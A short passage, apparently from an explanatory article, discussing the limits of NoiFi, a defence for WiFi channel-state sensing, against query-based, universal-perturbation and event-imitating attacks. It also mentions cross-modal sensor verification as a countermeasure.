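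The researchers left out attacks that use only the model's outputs because these were too slow for live sensing. One needed 8,040 queries and 37 seconds for each input. The time limit doesn't apply to a universal perturbation, though, because an attacker can prepare it in advance. NoiFi takes about 10 milliseconds per input on a desktop computer with a graphics card, but its speed on a router is unknown.

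NoiFi is also unsuited to attacks that imitate a real event. If a reflecting panel recreates the CSI of someone breathing, the reconstruction network may reconstruct the whole pattern as if it were genuine, leaving no unusual noise to detect. Han and colleagues list cross-modal verification, which checks one type of sensor against another, as a defence for radio sensing. For example, a pressure sensor in the bed could show that the bed is empty, unless the attacker can spoof that sensor too.
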